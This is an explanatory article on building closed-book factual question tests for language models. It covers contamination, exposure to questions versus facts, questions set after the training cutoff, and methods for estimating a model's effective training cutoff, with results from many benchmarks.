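# Designing closed-book factual question tests that a language model cannot have memorised

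## Closed-book questions, few-shot prompts and contamination

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Closed-book question answering means answering factual questions from those weights alone, without documents or search. For example, the test set that Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) built for *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* includes this question about a British satellite broadcaster: "What year did BSkyB acquire Sky Italia?" The answer is 2014, and a model that gives it has either recalled the date or guessed it.

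The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, who compared the model to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. They contrasted the task with two older ones. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage that contains the answer and has to find it there, such as a date in an article about BSkyB. In open-book answering, the model may search a collection such as Wikipedia but isn't told where the answer is. A wrong answer in reading comprehension means that the model misread the passage, while in open-book answering the search may have failed. In closed-book answering, it means that the fact is missing from the weights or that the model could not retrieve it.

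A model's closed-book score is a poor guide to how well it answers with search or from supplied documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran all three kinds of test on the same models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on closed-book questions (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on supplied documents (69.0% against 74.2%). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% closed-book and 73.2% with search. The three tests use different questions, so the gaps between a model's scores do not measure the value of a search engine.

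### Training and the cutoff

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns most of its factual knowledge from a huge general corpus of web pages, books and encyclopedias. Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about Franklin Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. Their model, Google's T5, practised restoring words that the researchers had cut from sentences like this one, and could later give the date when asked, without anyone first having to write the fact as a question.

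After pretraining, post-training uses smaller, more selective data to shape how the model responds to requests. For example, Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data, was pretrained on text from collections named Dolma 3 and Dolmino. Its post-training sets contain example responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and problems for reinforcement learning.

The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data end. The web text used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, came from monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019, so no prompt could make the model recall an election held in 2021.

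### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

The prompt is the text that the tester gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt first shows some demonstrations, which are solved questions of the same kind, and a one-shot prompt shows one. The demonstrations do not change the model's weights and affect only the answer that follows them.

Demonstrations usually come from a part of the dataset that does not count towards the result. Dataset builders conventionally divide their questions into a training part for models to learn from, a development part for trying out settings, and a test part for the final score. WebQuestions, a set of queries that people typed into a web search engine, has 3,778 training questions but came without a development part, so Wang and colleagues split its test questions into two halves of 1,016 each.

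Later practice largely follows the procedure of Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They took three closed-book datasets from Roberts and colleagues: WebQuestions (search queries), Natural Questions (search queries with answers in Wikipedia) and TriviaQA (questions from quiz-league websites). For each question, they drew 64 demonstrations at random from that dataset's training part. They wrote each demonstration as a question line and an answer line, put the new question at the end with its answer line empty, and let the model continue. The number of demonstrations depended partly on how much text GPT-3 could take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. Where a dataset had separate development and test parts, they tried several numbers of demonstrations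 on the development part and ran only the best on the test part.

| Percentage correct | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no demonstrations | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one demonstration | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, 64 demonstrations | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Best T5 model, after further training on the dataset | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |

GPT-3's weights were the same in both WebQuestions runs, so the jump from 14.4% to 41.5% does not reflect new knowledge. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training data, and that the demonstrations let it adapt. If so, the zero-shot score badly understated GPT-3's knowledge, because it also depended on whether the model could work out what sort of answer was expected. This is the main reason to use demonstrations in a knowledge test.

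Testers now often use fewer demonstrations. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used five in each TriviaQA prompt when it probed four open base models (models released without post-training).

### What counts as contamination

Researchers agree that test material in the training data can spoil a test, but they agree less on what counts as test material. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that different works define contamination in subtly different ways. For closed-book tests the differences are large, because the broadest definitions would count every such test as contaminated.

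A recent classification, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), sorts cases by the safeguard that each one defeats. Three of its types matter most here.

- Direct contamination: the test items and their answers are in the training data, whether from pretraining or post-training. Partial paraphrases of an item belong here too.
- Derivative contamination: the items never leaked, but the material from which someone wrote them is in the training data.
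- Temporal contamination: the training cutoff falls after the event in question, so a model can recall the outcome where the test meant it to reason or forecast.

Whether a case counts as direct or derivative depends on whether holding back the test would have prevented the exposure. Another type covers new items built on a familiar template. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) produced something like it when they trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half. The danger is probably smaller for trivia, since a hundred solved questions about takeovers do not supply the date of another one, though they may well teach the answer style.

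An older scheme, from *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024), ranks cases from most to least severe: test items with their answers, test items without answers, information about the test such as its label distribution, and text on the same topic or from the same source.

Temporal contamination, where the training cutoff is later than the event, is a problem when testing whether a model can forecast elections. Derivative contamination, where the training data contain the source text but not the questions, may be a problem when testing reasoning over a document. A closed-book test requires both conditions. Contamination in this setting therefore means only that test questions, answers or close variants are present in the training data and inflate the score. The definition includes inflation because models can memorise test items without answering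 them any better, as in earlier experiments that *Excess Separability* (2026) cites.

### Fact exposure and question exposure

Fact exposure is the wanted kind of exposure, and means that the model's training data contained the fact, in any wording. Question exposure is the harmful kind, and means that the data contained the test question with its answer, or a close variant. The Wikipedia passage behind the BSkyB question includes the words "Following BSkyB's 2014 acquisition of Sky Italia", which is enough for fact exposure.

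| Text in the training data | Kind of exposure | What the answer "2014" then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the purchase | None | A guess, or an inference from related facts |
| The Wikipedia sentence | Fact exposure | Recall of a fact from ordinary text |
| "What year did BSkyB acquire Sky Italia?" followed by "2014" | Question exposure | Possibly no more than recall of the test item |
| "When did BSkyB buy Sky Italia?" followed by "2014" | Question exposure, through a close variant | The same |

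A closed-book test must ask about facts that appeared in the model's training data, since the model cannot recall any others. Cheng and colleagues therefore required that Wikipedia support every answer, assuming that all developers train on Wikipedia.

Training a language model on a fact does not guarantee that the model can recall it. Wang and colleagues gave BART, a language model of T5's generation, extra training on Wikipedia passages, then tested whether it could restore answers blanked out of them. It restored 87.3% of the blanks when trained on 20 passages, but 3.9% when trained on 6,020. In a separate run, training on all the passages behind their questions raised its closed-book accuracy from 1.5% to 1.8%. BART is tiny by present standards and these percentages will not carry over to current models, but the purpose of a closed-book test is still to measure whether a model can produce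 a fact from its training text.

The 500 questions are a sample from which the tester infers what share of similar facts the model knows. Leaked questions are no longer a fair sample, even though the model has memorised text either way. Suppose a model knows a share k of such facts and has also memorised the answers to a random share c of the test from leaked copies. Its expected score is c + (1 − c)k, which is too high by c(1 − k). A model that knows 40% of the facts and has memorised a fifth of the test scores 52%, a gain of 12 points. One that knows 80% gains only 4 points from the same leak, so the error also narrows the gap between weak and strong models.

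There is evidence that models take this shortcut. In an analysis by Wang and colleagues, BART was trained on the WebQuestions training set and then answered 609 of the held-out questions correctly. For 604 of those, its answer had already appeared among the training answers, although about 41% of the correct answers to the held-out questions had not. BART was mostly reusing training answers, but someone who saw only its score would have credited it with general knowledge.

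Others also distinguish leaked test items from background knowledge. When Brown and colleagues found source passages from reading tests in GPT-3's training data, without the questions and answers, they reasoned that the model had gained only background information. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, searches the web for each question and flags it only if a page contains the item itself, exactly or almost exactly, rather than just the relevant knowledge.

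"Close variant" is hard to define. Spiesberger and colleagues treat a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This definition works for their programming and logic problems, but applied literally to trivia, it would also count the Wikipedia sentence as a duplicate, and the distinction would be lost. For factual questions, the definition has to depend on form, so a close variant is a text that contains the same question in different words, along with the answer.

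### Leaks through the prompt and through the training data

A prompt leak occurs when a scored question, or a close variant of it, appears among the demonstrations with its answer, which the model can copy. GPT-3's procedure mostly avoided this by taking demonstrations from the training part of each dataset. The exception was the Winograd set, which consists of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. That set has no separate training part, so Brown and colleagues took the demonstrations from the same questions they scored.

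Test questions can overlap with training questions even when the two sets are properly split. According to figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce, 27.5% of WebQuestions test questions have a counterpart with a similar meaning in the training set, and the share is about a third for Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This overlap can have helped GPT-3 only a little. If each affected question has one counterpart among the 3,778 WebQuestions training questions, a random draw of 64 demonstrations includes it 1.7% of the time, so roughly one test question in 200 has its counterpart in the prompt. But a tester who picks the most similar demonstrations for each question will include the counterpart nearly every time. Testers can prevent this by reserving a pool of demonstrations that is never scored and removing near-duplicates of the scored questions from it. Anyone who has the prompts can check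 that this was done.

A leak through the training data is harder to deal with than one through the prompt, because the tester cannot undo it and usually cannot see the data. It also distorts comparisons more, because it helps only the models that trained on the questions, whereas a prompt leak is available to every model in the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some base models now reproduce whole test questions with their answers. Leaks also occur after pretraining. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test, word for word, in one of Olmo 3's post-training sets, an error that its developers have since fixed. Xu and colleagues now seem to have been too hopeful in judging the risk to be much lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining on the grounds that fine-tuning sets are small and controlled.

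The tester can control when the questions are written, who sees them and which events they concern. If a question concerns an event after the training cutoff, neither the question nor its answer can be in the training data, so the model can only guess, infer or decline to answer.

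## Deciding what the test should measure

Post-cutoff questions keep leaked answers out of a test, but they seem to defeat its purpose because they cannot measure stored knowledge. A model that correctly answers 3% of questions about last month might correctly answer most questions about twentieth-century history or almost none.

Such questions have other uses, such as showing how often a model guesses correctly or whether it admits that it doesn't know. What a score means depends on whether the model saw the fact in training and, separately, on whether it saw the question.

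| | Question not seen | Question seen |
|---|---|---|
| Fact seen in ordinary text | Stored knowledge, plus a few lucky guesses | An unknown mixture of stored knowledge and memorised test items |
| Fact not seen in ordinary text | The guess rate | Memorised test items or, if the answer has since changed, out-of-date answers |

Cases in the bottom-right cell do exist, even though a question with its answer states the fact. Some facts are so obscure that the training data contain them only as a test item, and other facts change. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, asked which sports team Lionel Messi belongs to. A model trained before his move to Inter Miami has probably seen that question with the answer Paris Saint-Germain. The test was not closed-book, since they supplied an up-to-date article and, in one version, a choice of answers. In that version, Mistral-Nemo still chose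 the outdated option 13.3% of the time for recent changes, up from 6.4% for earlier ones. The effect would presumably be larger without the article.

A clean test stays in the left-hand column, and its purpose decides the row.

### Matching the design to the purpose

| What the tester wants to know | Facts to use | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| How much the model has stored | From before the cutoff, in newly written questions that nobody has published | Share correct |
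| How often guesses succeed | From after the cutoff | Share correct, which is the guess rate |
| Whether the model admits ignorance or invents answers | From after the cutoff | Shares of abstentions and of wrong answers |
| How well the model forecasts | From after the cutoff, with outcomes that the tester knows | Accuracy of the stated probabilities |
| What documents or new training add | From after the cutoff, or from private sources | Score before and after the addition |

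The closed-book part of the leaderboard by Cheng and colleagues comes close to the right design for measuring stored knowledge. It has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia. Half are private, and the competition platform Kaggle runs every model. The researchers favoured less common topics and kept only questions that were hard for a group of open models, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76.4% is not the share of all Wikipedia facts that the model has stored.

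Keeping the questions private matters because a rising score on a public set is ambiguous. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a trivia set that OpenAI released in 2024, argues that the original's questions were so repetitive that better scores could reflect either better recall or a fit to the set's quirks.

The share of correct answers also depends on how readily a model answers. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only the correct answers could suggest that the newer model knows more facts, when it may just be more willing to guess. To address this, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test covering several industries and academic fields, scores a wrong answer below an abstention.

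Guesses can succeed surprisingly often. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses 300 questions built from wiki pages about the video game Minecraft that did not exist before April 2025. The open model GPT-OSS 120B, whose published cutoff predates all of those pages, scored 19.8% without any documents. The researchers attribute this to guessing from the game's older rules. A model that knows which enchantments iron tools accept can guess that new copper tools accept them too.

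The lowest guess rate for any model family was 7.6%, and the rates differ partly because some models are more willing to guess than others. GPT-OSS 120B abstained on 2% of the questions. The two GPT-5 models in the study abstained on more than 40%, but were right more often when they answered (26.7% against 20.3% for GPT-OSS). Thakur and colleagues used the guess rate as a baseline for models with no published cutoff. A score well above 20% would have suggested that a model had trained on the new pages, and none of these models scored that high.

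A test of whether a model admits ignorance needs more categories than right and wrong. One of the Minecraft questions was how many points of protection copper horse armour gives, and the correct answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B gave a made-up figure of 8. Qwen3 32B, which had older wiki pages to consult, answered 0 on the grounds that no such armour existed. Thakur and colleagues count neither response as an abstention, the second because the model had no basis for denying that the item existed. They tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. Without documents, the models abstained in 17.1% of responses on average, made denials like Qwen's in 32.4%, and attempted an answer in about half.

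Abstention rates differ widely between tests, even for the same model. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model 1,713 news questions, mainly to estimate where its training data end. Gemma 3 4B declined to answer 13% of the questions about events after the last detected drop in knowledge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. In the Minecraft test, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 45% of the questions, and on 7% with extended reasoning on. The prompts probably explain much of this gap. Pęzik and colleagues told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary, and some of their questions contained the date of the event. Thakur and colleagues removed questions that contained a month, a year or words such as "new", and their prompt did not warn that the game might have changed.

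How often a model abstains on questions about unseen events may also be a poor guide to whether it will make up details about obscure things it did see in training. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models abstained more readily on wholly fabricated artworks and research papers than on little-known real ones, perhaps because the real ones had left traces in the training data.

A forecasting test needs events after the model's cutoff to rule out temporal contamination. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured this effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs, although they were supposed to forecast as if they did not know the outcome, and 0.24 on later questions.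 The two groups were about equally hard for human forecasters on the website Metaculus, who scored 0.232 and 0.243. The error also jumped at the model's own cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the models' apparent skill on the earlier questions therefore came from memory.

A post-cutoff question can test either forecasting or abstention, but the two tests need different prompts. A forecasting prompt should push the model to give its best estimate, while an abstention prompt must let it decline to answer.

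Finally, a closed-book score can serve as a baseline before a model receives documents, a search tool or further training, in which case the tester wants the score to be low. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first ran models without tools on BrowseComp, an older set of difficult web-search questions. The best model answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts, so a good part of its score with search may have come from memory. People then wrote 335 new questions that each depended on a fact from the previous 90 days and avoided world-famous events. Every model scored below 2% on these without tools. Recency alone might not have been enough because, according to the paper, broad knowledge of the world can let a model answer a question that never leaked.

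*RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, took the easier approach of discarding questions. Three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the files, and the researchers dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. Test designers can also use private material. *ToolSense* (2026) trained a small model on a company's catalogue of 8,283 software tools that had never been public, so any above-chance accuracy on questions about those tools came from that training.

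### FutureBench: questions from both sides of the cutoff

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models closed-book questions on both earlier and later events. They were studying when a model gives up a correct answer because a supplied passage contradicts it, so they needed to know what each model would answer without a passage.

Lai and Huang took their 3,629 questions from TiEBe, a 2025 dataset about notable events with known dates. Of these, 1,827 are about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the reported cutoffs of all six models in the study. Lai and Huang left out the months in between, when the cutoffs fall.

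In this closed-book probe, each model answered each question once and had to give a fixed reply if it did not know the answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers. The figures below for earlier events exclude two questions with incomplete results, leaving 1,825.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 41.0% | 1.3% |
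| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 52.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 59.8% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 62.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 77.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | Not tested | 1.8% |

On the earlier events, the models were mostly recalling stored facts. TiEBe appeared after all of the reported cutoffs, so if those dates are right, the models had not trained on its questions. Scores on the later events almost entirely reflect how often the models guess correctly. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1 are 37 points apart on the earlier events and 3 points apart on the later ones, so a tester who used only the later questions would have missed nearly all of the difference in what they know.

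Knowing what each model could answer unaided also helped interpret the main experiment. Lai and Huang gave the models passages that contained a false answer, with a prompt to check the passage but treat it as the primary source. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer more often with this prompt than with one that let it rely on its own knowledge. The increase was 37.3 points on questions it had answered correctly in the probe and 13.9 points on the rest. An average over all the earlier questions would have hidden how often the prompt led the model to replace a correct answer with the false one.

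### Why a date alone does not show what a model knows

DeepSeek-V3 failed on 59% of the earlier events, although all of them happened before its cutoff. A date before the cutoff shows only that the fact could have been in the training data, not that it was there or that the model can recall it.

A model may also be able to answer a question dated after its training cutoff from what it learned before then. In the later set, o4-mini correctly gave 14 October 2025 as the day Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, but Microsoft had announced that date years in advance. It also correctly named the office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022, a question that was in the later set only because it came from an entry for April 2026. A third question was how long the Boko Haram insurgency had lasted by April 2026, which a model can work out from the year it began. o4-mini has the joint-earliest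 cutoff in the table, so later training data probably don't explain its 10.0%. Questions like these, along with a greater readiness to guess, are more plausible explanations.

Wu and colleagues make the same objection to tests that simply collect recent material, since a newly published exam question may rest on old knowledge. The date on which the answer first became available has to fall after the cutoff, and that date may be well before the event.

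The cutoff can be uncertain too. Lai and Huang used October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, following its developer's system card, but the same card gives November 2024, the first month of the later set, as the end of the public training data. Only 1.8% of answers were correct, so the overlap can't have mattered much here. Testers can also estimate the effective cutoff by experiment.

One remedy is to ask the model about each event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) needed a model that knew nothing about certain news events. The researchers asked the model about 20 candidate events and excluded the 12 it said it had reliable knowledge of. This relied on the model's own account of what it knew, which is weaker evidence than checked answers.

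The model could also lack information about an event but have information about some of the things said about it. When it was given false claims to judge about the eight remaining events, it reported having no basis for a verdict on 55% to 63% of the claims about the Paris Olympics and three other events. It reported this for only 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy stories about the forum are much older than that meeting.

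A correct answer to a probe may be a guess, and a wrong answer may come from a model that was trained on the fact but failed to retrieve it on that attempt. The tester therefore needs the date to establish what cannot have been in the training data, and the probe to find out what the model can produce.

### Renewing the questions

Post-cutoff questions age, because the next generation of models will have trained on the events. Lai and Huang give these rules for renewing their set:

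- Keep each old set unchanged and rerun it on new models, for which the events may now fall before the cutoff.
- Build a new set from more recent events, to the same requirements.
- Repeat the closed-book probe for every model and configuration.
- Report the old and new sets separately, because a change of questions alters both the period and the difficulty.
- Preserve the questions, event dates, answers, passages, prompts, model outputs and judgements, and record the access dates and exact model versions where possible.

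They did not keep the access dates or exact versions themselves, so they cannot rule out that a provider changed a model between runs.

Rerunning an old question set measures stored knowledge less well. Lai and Huang plan to publish their questions with the answers, and any model trained after that may have seen both. If it had, its score would mix knowledge with memorised items and belong in the right-hand column of the two-by-two table. A tester who wants to reuse post-cutoff questions as a knowledge test has to keep them private from the start.

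### An example with three models

Suppose a tester in December 2026 wants to measure how often three models give made-up answers about events that cannot be in their training data. Model A's developer reports a training cutoff of January 2026, and Model B's reports March 2026. Model C's developer reports no cutoff but released the model's weights on 20 August 2026.

This purpose calls for questions about facts from after the model's training cutoff and a prompt that allows the model to decline. The main result is the share of questions to which the model gives a specific but wrong answer. The tester records abstentions and correct answers separately, and treats a correct answer as a guess or an inference. An unusually high number of correct answers would be a reason to check whether the model could have known the facts.

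The events have to be unknown to all three models. An event on 10 April 2026 is later than both reported cutoffs, but Model C may have trained on news about it. If so, C could appear to invent less than A and B simply because it knew some of the answers. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, has the same problem. It sets aside the 254 puzzles posted since 1 May 2026 to check for training exposure. That date is later than the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models it tests, but the other three have cutoffs in June 2026, so the check does not work for them.

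For Model C, the release date at least sets a limit: the weights released on 20 August 2026 cannot contain anything that happened later.

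## Finding where a model's training data end

A model's release date is a safe upper limit for the end of its training data but often a loose one, because developers usually stop collecting data some months before they publish a model. Three other dates may be available. The first is the reported cutoff, which is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The second is the date the model will usually output when asked for its cutoff. The third is the effective cutoff, which is the date up to which tests detect knowledge of events or a given source in the model.

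In some of the figures that Pęzik and colleagues collected, these dates are years apart. They estimate a model's effective cutoff as the date when its scores on news questions drop, and some models have two such drops.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Model's own answer | Drop in scores | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | August 2024 |
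| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | May 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 | August 2025 |

To write post-cutoff questions, the tester needs the last date on which any text could have entered the training data. Placing that date too late is safer than placing it too early, because the tester only loses some usable events. If the date is too early, some of the events will appear in some models' training data, and the scores will no longer measure what the tester thinks they do.

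### What developers report

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released on 1 September, lists two dates, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the latter being the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of training data. A tester who used February as the cutoff for Haiku 4.5 would ask it about five months of events that it may have trained on.

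Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the date June 2026 for the company's newest models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) and refers to another page for the two separate cutoffs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a cutoff of March 2026 but states that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. A tester who probed only those domains would place the end of the training data 14 months too early.

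Several Chinese developers don't report a training cutoff. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, looked for the reported cutoffs of eight leading models and found none for Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. The only Chinese model for which they found one was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which came out in April 2026 and has a reported cutoff of December 2024. For the other four Chinese models, testers have only the release date and what they can learn by experiment.

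### Comparing versions of the same page

One way to estimate an effective cutoff is to find out which version of a changing document a model predicts best. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, did this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it)).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity tends to be lower on text from the model's training data, especially text that appears there many times.

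The researchers collected the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Samples of only 100 pages gave the same dates.

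The method found the expected month for some models. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues could search these models' training data, and they found two causes for the mismatch. The first is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A 2023 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as early as 2016. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

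The second cause is that developers' filters for repeated documents miss copies that differ only in white space or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate in the training data. One dataset excluded every page from wikipedia.org and still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. Deliberate repetition can instead make the effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, and when Pythia's developers trained a version of the model without the repeats, that version had an earlier effective cutoff.

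Testers cannot use an effective cutoff as the start date for post-cutoff questions. RedPajama's was estimated at mid-2019, but the model had trained on Wikipedia as it stood in March 2023. A tester who relied on the estimate would have included more than three years of events that were in the training data. The method estimates which version of a source dominates what the model learned, rather than when its training data end.

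### The year that a model assumes

A more recent method uses verb tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had 13 base models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model will favour "was" or "were" if it treats the year as past, and "is", "are" or "will" if it treats the year as present or future. The researchers defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the present and future forms were more probable than the past forms.

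The year estimated from verb tense was on average 0.85 years from the end of the pretraining data, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which *Dated Data* used to date a model's Wikipedia text. Its estimate of March 2020 for Pythia is correct for Wikipedia, but counts as a six-month error here because Pythia's other data run to September 2020. For newer models, the difference is too large to explain this way. Llama 3.1 8B has data up to December 2023, but the perplexity method estimated May 2019, while verb tense gave 2022.

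An average error of ten months is still too large for a test about the last three months. Including a month in the phrase reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months, and produced an estimated cutoff of January 2029 for one model.

The study also helps to explain why a model's own answer is a poor guide to where its training data end. Before post-training, the two OLMo 2 models gave different years for different prompts, with averages between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After fine-tuning on example responses, both always answered 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data. A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, could then change the stated year to the target year for 94.6% of 351 targets, but it shifted the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7% of cases.

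van Adrichem and colleagues asked for the current year and not for the training cutoff, but models probably learn to state a cutoff in much the same way. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 is also the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, so the model may have picked it up from text by or about older OpenAI models.

### Scoring answers to dated questions

Perplexity and verb tense both require the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which many commercial services do not provide. LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only the model's answers. It works as follows:

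1. The researchers collected about seven news questions for each week from January 2021 to October 2025, choosing ones that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke.
2. They put every question to every model, with permission to answer "I don't know".
3. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for full agreement. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).
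4. They put the scores in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find the dates at which the average changed.
5. They also calculated how often the model abstained before and after each change.

PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) divides a series into stretches and looks for the division with the lowest value of

cost of stretch 1 + cost of stretch 2 + … + β × (number of changes).

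To find changes in an average, the algorithm usually measures how poorly a stretch fits by summing the squared differences between its scores and their mean. Adding more changes nearly always lowers the total across all stretches, so without the penalty β the algorithm would cut the series into tiny pieces.

Suppose eight scores in date order are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their mean is 1, and their total squared error as a single stretch is 6. A cut in the middle gives two stretches with means of 1.75 and 0.25 and a combined squared error of 1.5. If the penalty β is 2 per cut, the total falls from 6 to 3.5 and the algorithm accepts the cut. A second cut would reduce the error by at most another 0.25 and add a penalty of 2, so the algorithm rejects it. The algorithm is called "pruned" because it saves time by ruling out dates that cannot belong to the best division. The tester does not have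 to decide in advance how many changes to look for, but the choice of β affects how large a drop must be to count.

Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 before the drops that PELT detected on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and its abstentions rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. This agrees with the reported cutoff of November 2024, although the cutoff date in the model's own answers was about a year earlier.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. The last column below is the mean score divided by the share of questions the model answered, assuming abstentions scored 0.

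| Model and period of events | Mean score | Abstentions | Mean score when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | About 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, before September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

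### Abstentions that look like ignorance

Claude Sonnet 4's first drop consists entirely of extra abstentions. When the model did answer, it was as accurate about events in 2023 and 2024 as about earlier ones. It may have known less about the later events and recognised this, or it may have known them about as well but learned in post-training to be cautious about anything recent. Either explanation would produce the same scores, because "I don't know" earns 0 whether or not the model could have given the answer. A tester can tell which is right by repeating the questions with a prompt that demands a best guess. If the model then answers the later questions about as accurately as the earlier ones, it had the knowledge.

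Caution cannot explain the drop for GPT-OSS-120B, because the answers that it did give also became much worse.

The February 2023 drop in Claude Sonnet 4's scores probably doesn't mark a training cutoff of any kind. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's initial pretraining may have used data up to early 2023, followed by selective updates. But 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop between 12 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web data these companies share may have become sparser. Claude Sonnet 4's monthly average on the test's online leaderboard was also back at 1.21 for November 2024, slightly above its average for 2021.

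### Why a drop does not mark the end of the data

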